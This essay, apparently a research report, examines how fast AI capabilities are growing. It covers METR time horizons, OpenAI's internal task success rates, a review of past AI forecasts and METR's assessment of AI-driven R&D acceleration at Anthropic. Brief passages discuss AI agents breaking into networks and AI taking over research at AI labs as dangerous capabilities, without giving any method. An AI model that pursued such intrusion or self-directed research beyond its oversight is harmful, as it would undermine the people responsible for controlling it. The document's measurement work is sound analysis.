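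| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Even if a fifth of the requests were hopeless, the 80% horizon would be under an hour. A curve through two points is crude, especially when extended from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But the check still supports Naam's main claim that, on this work, AI is reliable only for tasks that take minutes, not hours.

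The benchmark may not be wrong by a factor of 33, because an hour of work means something different in the two cases. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's freelancers started without that familiarity. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap at OpenAI is only a factor of about 3.3, or 1.7 doublings, which the November trend would cover in about six months. If none of it applies, the gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half on the same trend.

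The agents' success rates also vary widely by type of task, which an average doesn't show. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they managed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim can be true even though agents working alone fail at most tasks of four to eight hours.

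The relevant level depends on the danger in question. An agent trying to break into an unfamiliar company's network is in much the same position as METR's freelancers, because it has no inside knowledge and can tell whether it got in. For that kind of task, METR's figures may be more accurate than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures are a better guide to whether AI can take over research at an AI company.

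### Work that requires judgment

METR's November update also tested two kinds of work that have no simple right answer. In the first, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results.

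This is probably because developers have used reinforcement learning mostly on work that a program can check. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a research direction was worth choosing, and a person might not know for a year.

Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index. A leading score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee work of that standard.

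Another measure of open-ended work is METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed wage. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so on budgets above $3,300 people were better value than any of the models. All six models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2.

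These results are strong evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in jobs that consist largely of judgment. They show almost nothing about how AI's judgment has changed over time, because nobody evaluated earlier models in the same way. If a 2026 model designs no useful tests, models from 2024 might have been just as bad or much worse.

### Disputes about the slope

Errors in the human times would affect the slope only if they were larger for long tasks than for short ones. They may be, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. But the error would have to be very large to matter much. The horizon doubled 7.9 times in the 37 months between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, or once every 4.7 months. If METR had overestimated the times for long tasks by a factor of three and got the short ones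 right, the horizon would have doubled 6.3 times, or once every 5.9 months.

The shortage of hard tasks is a bigger obstacle to telling whether growth has recently sped up. METR estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which it begins to fail, and the best models of early 2026 failed very few tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. At 4.3 months per doubling, the gap between those two figures equals about 16 months of progress. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed just how noisy this estimate was. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but timing people on long tasks costs the most.

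The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, January's larger task set shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but acknowledges that they measure a slightly different trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

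Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training and a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test that gave models no external tools, although the earlier record for that test covers only about a year. METR's review of Anthropic put the company's recent progress at very roughly twice the earlier pace, but it too relied on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). There is therefore fairly good evidence that progress has accelerated on work a program can check, but little evidence either way about other work.

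A more basic objection is that no such scale can show acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can put models in order but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for claims such as "AI is improving twice as fast as before", which assume that equal steps on the scale are equal gains. It matters much less for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular week-long task, because a forecaster needs only the order of the models and their dates.

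Naam's second argument concerns the rate of improvement on real work, where he finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's published percentages partly support this. Applying the same calculation to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, they were 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate, while the 80% horizon was on course to double in about a year and a half.

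Agents were getting much better at long tasks but only a little more dependable on short ones. The finding about short tasks is less certain, because it comes from extending the curve well below two hours. The tasks also changed over the period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement might reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. The true growth would be slower than the figures suggest if researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and faster if they had started handing over harder work of the same length. The September post supports the second explanation, because it found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time.

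If both rates held for another year, to October 2027, OpenAI's agents would complete half of the tasks that take its researchers about 12 hours, but would succeed on 80% only for tasks that take about 25 minutes.

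## How past forecasts about AI turned out

People have made forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many can now be checked. Some forecasters reasoned from what AI could not yet do and others from how fast it was improving, and both groups have made serious mistakes. One dispute between them is unusually well documented because the two sides bet money on what a computer would be able to draw.

### Scott Alexander's bet on image models

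In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could produce good pictures but often failed to follow instructions accurately. If someone asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, most of the shapes and colours would appear, but often in the wrong arrangement. The ability to combine parts as described is called compositionality. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that a true solution might be as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor added that Alexander had also been naive in 2020, when he predicted that language models would be several orders of magnitude larger by about 2022.

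They bet $100. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model five descriptions, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists:

1. in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
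4. as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Allowing ten tries per scene makes the bet easier to win than it looks. A model that drew each scene correctly once in 15 attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten tries, and so an even chance of winning the bet.

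Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. He had used Google's Imagen, which refused to draw people, so he asked for robots instead. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures as successes. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama picture, because the bell looked more like a globe, and none thought the robot in the basketball picture looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, raters preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to Imagen's for two of the five scenes. Surge passed only the cat picture, and Alexander agreed to wait.

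Progress was slower than many people expected. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the crowd put the chance at 90%. But in January 2024, Surge's Edwin Chen judged that DALL-E 3 had got only two of the bet's five scenes right, with the llama in one scene still missing the bell on its tail.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five scenes right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander was right that image models would manage such scenes by the bet's deadline, but this took about three years rather than the few months he first expected. 4o still failed a harder prompt he made up for the occasion, in which a fox wearing lipstick had to hold a basketball, read a newspaper and carry a raven with a key in its mouth.

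In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked 4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

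Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Marcus found 4o much better than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a scene he described with a scientist, a nightclub, a frisbee and a basketball. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image models got wrong in 2022. Still, one good picture doesn't settle his forecast for 2027, because that forecast is about whether failures are easy to find.

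### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought this was so obvious that no text anywhere explains it, so even a model as powerful as a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions like this without difficulty. The mistake was to assume that a model can learn only what text states outright. Stories contain plenty of moved tables, spilled drinks and sliding plates, and a model that has learned how objects behave will predict the next word in those stories better. Newer models also train on pictures, so they are a less reliable test of what a model can learn from text alone.

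In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun later asked why AI can't learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher as quickly as a ten-year-old, or learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old. This comparison has held up much better than the failed prediction. Language models could barely load a dishwasher in Artificial Analysis's tests. But the comparison is about how quickly AI learns physical skills, whereas the failed prediction was about what a model can know from reading.

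### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

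When the forecasters made their predictions, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. They expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were far out in the tails of the predicted ranges. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a test of understanding videos, but slower on a test of recognizing images altered to fool the system.

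Steinhardt did no better than the forecasters. He had been surprised that they expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he suspects that most researchers would have guessed lower still. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to luck. Google released the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They also had hardly any trend to extend, because few models had been tested on MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at other benchmarks instead, such as LAMBADA, where scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year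 of publication.

A year later, the forecasts were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his published predictions with the results. The score on MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the score on MMLU was somewhat above his median. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt attributes some of the experts' improvement to effort, because they now had to write down numbers, while their earlier guesses had mostly been made in hallway conversation.

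### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions resolved so far.

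One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
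|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that good forecasters give a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but here four outcomes were surprising in the same direction. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. However closely the outcomes were linked, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of at most 2.3% that all four would occur.

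The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change therefore works reasonably well for world affairs in general, but it would have failed badly on these AI questions. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear relationship to their beliefs about catastrophe, so the Olympiad result doesn't show that the people most worried about AI are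 right.

### Ajeya Cotra's revisions

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, is known for a 2020 report that put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. She later moved the date earlier. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes the late date mainly to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve, for which only one study existed at the time. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but she has also made many short-term ones.

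In January 2026, she graded her 2025 forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue, based on December sales, to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, which would explain part of that miss.

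A January 2026 forecast extended the trend in METR's 50% time horizon to the end of the year. The longest horizon was then just under five hours, and the trend pointed to a little under 20. The median forecast was raised to 24 hours in case growth was speeding up, and the 80th percentile was about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) calls the January forecast much too conservative and raises it to more than 100 hours.

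By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well above her first median and near the top of her first range, but less than half her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR's estimates are noisy for tasks this long. Still, she seems to have overcorrected after a single surprising measurement.

She had also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about a 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. By August, when Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them, AI had beaten a Pokémon game, earned full marks at the 2026 Olympiad and resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions. She counted the resolved questions as meeting, at least in spirit, her harder forecast about a publishable mathematics paper, although some readers doubted that AI could write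 up the results well enough.

AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. It was unclear whether it could organize even a children's birthday party, since she knew of no documented case in which an AI had planned one from start to finish. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

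### Simon, Hinton and driverless cars

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They still can't. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Simon reasoned from early programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, not from a measured trend. He took these programs as first steps toward machines that could do everything else. Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. It worked better for chess, where the goal was specific, than for "any work".

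In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the paper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

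Radiologists do more than analyze images. They also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility when a diagnosis is wrong, so even a system that beat them on every set of test images would not have replaced them by 2021. The advice to stop training radiologists was also riskier than the forecast behind it. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished radiology training around 2025, so if students had followed the advice, hospitals would be short of radiologists now.

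Forecasts about driverless cars were wrong in a similar way. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis for the following year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and such taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most people still drive themselves. Removing the driver is harder than demonstrating one good trip, because the car must also cope with the rare trip on which something strange happens.

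Public predictions like these often lack the clear test that a bet provides. Lee made a bet about autonomous vehicles with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010. Lee won when it came due in March 2026, and the two recorded a podcast about what they had got right and wrong.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast of fast progress. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It also includes many smaller milestones, so people can check whether events are following its timetable.

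AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The forecast was that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

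The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as coding agents that work for long stretches and personal assistants that few people use. They admit that some of these were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out. Outside reviews are more useful than this self-assessment. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three percentage points of the score the scenario expected on a computer-use test in August 2025, but a month late. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind, with the rest still emerging or impossible to test. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched and expected slower progress, now considers many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

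One milestone for the end of 2026 looks well out of reach. In a version of the forecasting model that matches the scenario's pace, AI completes 80% of programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Naam cites estimates of around nine hours for OpenAI's models, based on Epoch's index. Even at the fast doubling time of 3.6 months, closing that gap would take more than a year.

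The predictions that made the scenario famous are not due until 2027. Its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### What separates the hits from the misses

A fair way to compare the two styles of reasoning is to check how a no-change forecast would have done on the same question. A survey of 421 people, taken around the start of 2025, provides a useful set of questions for this. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The table combines two of the survey's questions with forecasts from Steinhardt's contest, *AI 2027* and Cotra.

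| Measure | Starting level | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |

A forecast of no change from the starting level would have been closer than the actual forecast only on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of about 24% while the survey was still open. Benchmarks also favour people who expect progress, because researchers build them from tasks that AI mostly fails but might soon manage, and a score of 2% has little room to fall.

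Optimistic forecasts have been less accurate when they depended on hospitals, roads or a caterer answering the phone. Hinton and the driverless-car companies expected a technical ability to change working life almost as soon as it existed. But adoption doesn't always lag behind test results. In 2025, Cotra, *AI 2027* and the survey's respondents all overestimated benchmark results or underestimated revenue. Companies can start paying for a coding assistant within days, because nobody has to license it or rebuild a street. For dangers that operate through computers, coding assistants are a better guide to the speed of adoption than driverless cars.

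Many of the people who missed a date say, like Hinton, that they were right about the direction. They may have been, but a forecast without a date can't be proved wrong and is little help in deciding when to prepare. Milestones have arrived both much later and much sooner than forecast. Chess took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted, while MATH scores reached 50% in less than a year, when forecasters had expected it to take nearly four. With errors of that size, something forecast to take four years could take one year or sixteen.

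These are some of the most striking errors on record, though, and typical ones are probably smaller. People remember embarrassing forecasts and repeat the ones that embarrass the other side. Sceptics tell the story of Simon and the radiologists. Believers in rapid progress tell the story of LeCun's table, or of the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that no AI would get A's on his exams by 2029 and saw GPT-4 get one about two months later. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) praises those who had simply trusted "the trendlines", but nobody keeps a list of the people who trusted a trend that did not continue.

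Questions written in advance and scored whatever the outcome give a better sample of forecasts, and their results are less dramatic. On five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the typical forecast was about right on two, too low by 13 and 20 percentage points on two others, and too high by 7 points on the fifth.

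## Whether the growth is likely to continue

Premise 4 of the present-limits argument is that nothing shows that much more capable systems are coming soon. The growth in AI's abilities so far is some evidence against this premise, but growth stops when its causes run out. AI has improved because developers have used more computing power and data, found better algorithms, and used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can check. In the past year, AI has also begun to speed up the research that produces its successors.

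### The "wall" of 2025

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a July 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the growth had already faded. It said that training models with ever more data and computing power had "hit a wall" and now brought diminishing returns. Letting models work for longer before answering had produced smaller gains, and only in fields with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5, which began as OpenAI's GPT-5 project, was only a modest improvement. The commentary called general intelligence remote and said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as a human technician.

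This soon proved wrong as a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month with a time horizon of about three hours, and by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week. Epoch AI tested which curve best predicted scores it had held back. On three of its four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. So the method that Brookings considered a disappointing substitute started a faster trend. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end under human supervision, according to company figures cited by Luisa Rodriguez of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

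Brookings was right that the gains were concentrated in work with clear answers, and they largely still are. It also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. That view hasn't really been tested, because developers changed their methods as well as scaling them up.

### Compute and what pays for it

More compute lets developers train a larger network on more text, or give it more practice, but the returns diminish in a regular way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% took another tenfold increase. Returns were already diminishing in the years when progress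 was fastest, and models kept improving because developers kept multiplying the compute. So diminishing returns in 2024 were not a sign that progress was about to stop.

AI companies may not be able to keep multiplying their training compute every year. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency names slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on growth. Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year. A company can't get several times more training compute from 15% more electricity unless its chips become much more efficient or it uses a growing share of the total. Both can happen for a few years, but a company's share can't keep growing indefinitely.

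The money could also run out. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in 2026. Revenue growing that fast can pay for a lot of chips, but investors have become nervous. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

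Share prices fall when investors expect lower profits, but a technology can keep improving even when profits disappoint. Internet use kept growing after internet shares collapsed in 2000. AI is more exposed to a loss of investment, though, because each new generation of models has generally cost more to train than the last. If investors stopped funding AI, growth in computing power would probably slow, but only after a delay, because data centres already under construction would still open.

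### Data and algorithms

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Developers can make more data by having a model attempt many problems, keeping the solutions that a program confirms, and training the next model on those. Brookings reports that David Silver of DeepMind and Richard Sutton go further, arguing that significant progress will require data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Computer environments can supply such data in large amounts, but practice at a task like running a hospital ward is slow, and mistakes can harm patients.

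Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so they have much the same effect as extra chips. Nobody knows how many improvements are left to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many of the best algorithms emerge only in very large training runs. In that case, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too, and developers couldn't count on better algorithms to make up for it.

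### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is probably the main reason models have improved so much at programming and mathematics since late 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of essays that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the network gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord read OpenAI's published charts as showing that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long.

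Developers could at first afford to scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a small base. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, doing ten times as much raises the total cost by 9%. If it takes up half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. This is why *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, a period that has a year left. The arithmetic is sound for the present method, but a more efficient one would change the numbers.

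Reinforcement learning might also keep improving AI only at the kind of work it trains AI to do. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI could keep getting better at optimizing benchmarks for AI research without improving at other valuable work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks something like this is happening. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

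Weak transfer is the best current reason to doubt forecasts of AI that can do every job, but it is a weaker reason to expect the measured growth to stop, since developers still have plenty of checkable tasks to train on. Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster lately, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

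### METR's review of Anthropic

The most important new evidence on premise 4 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's small team studied test scores, records of training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

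METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used the scores of Anthropic's released models and three internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain overall than that interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

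Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If it was catching up, that part of the speed-up can't last once it is in front. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, but came away convinced.

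#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Returns to compute diminish so regularly that a company multiplying its training compute by four each year would have to multiply it by sixteen each year to double its pace through compute alone. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR does not think any of them could explain why it has lasted.

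METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's help, the pace would be only about 1.2 times the old one.

The timing fits, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Staff also told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. In informal Slack polls, employees put the gain from the latest model as high as twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. So far, Claude mostly assists researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic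 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for fast progress could help the sale, so readers have reason to be cautious about the company's own numbers. The sale is less of a reason to doubt METR's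 conclusions, which McCandlish said METR was free to form independently.

Anthropic has since drawn a similar conclusion. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In August, its public risk report said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's latest filing for its share sale says the company has now crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

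### Rival explanations

Ord reads the same test scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Suppose the old pace was 10 points a year and the models gained 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points were a jump, the steady pace is 14 points a year, which matches Ord's figure of 1.4 times the old pace. Both readings fit the past year equally well, but Ord's implies a gain of 14 points next year, while the other implies 19.

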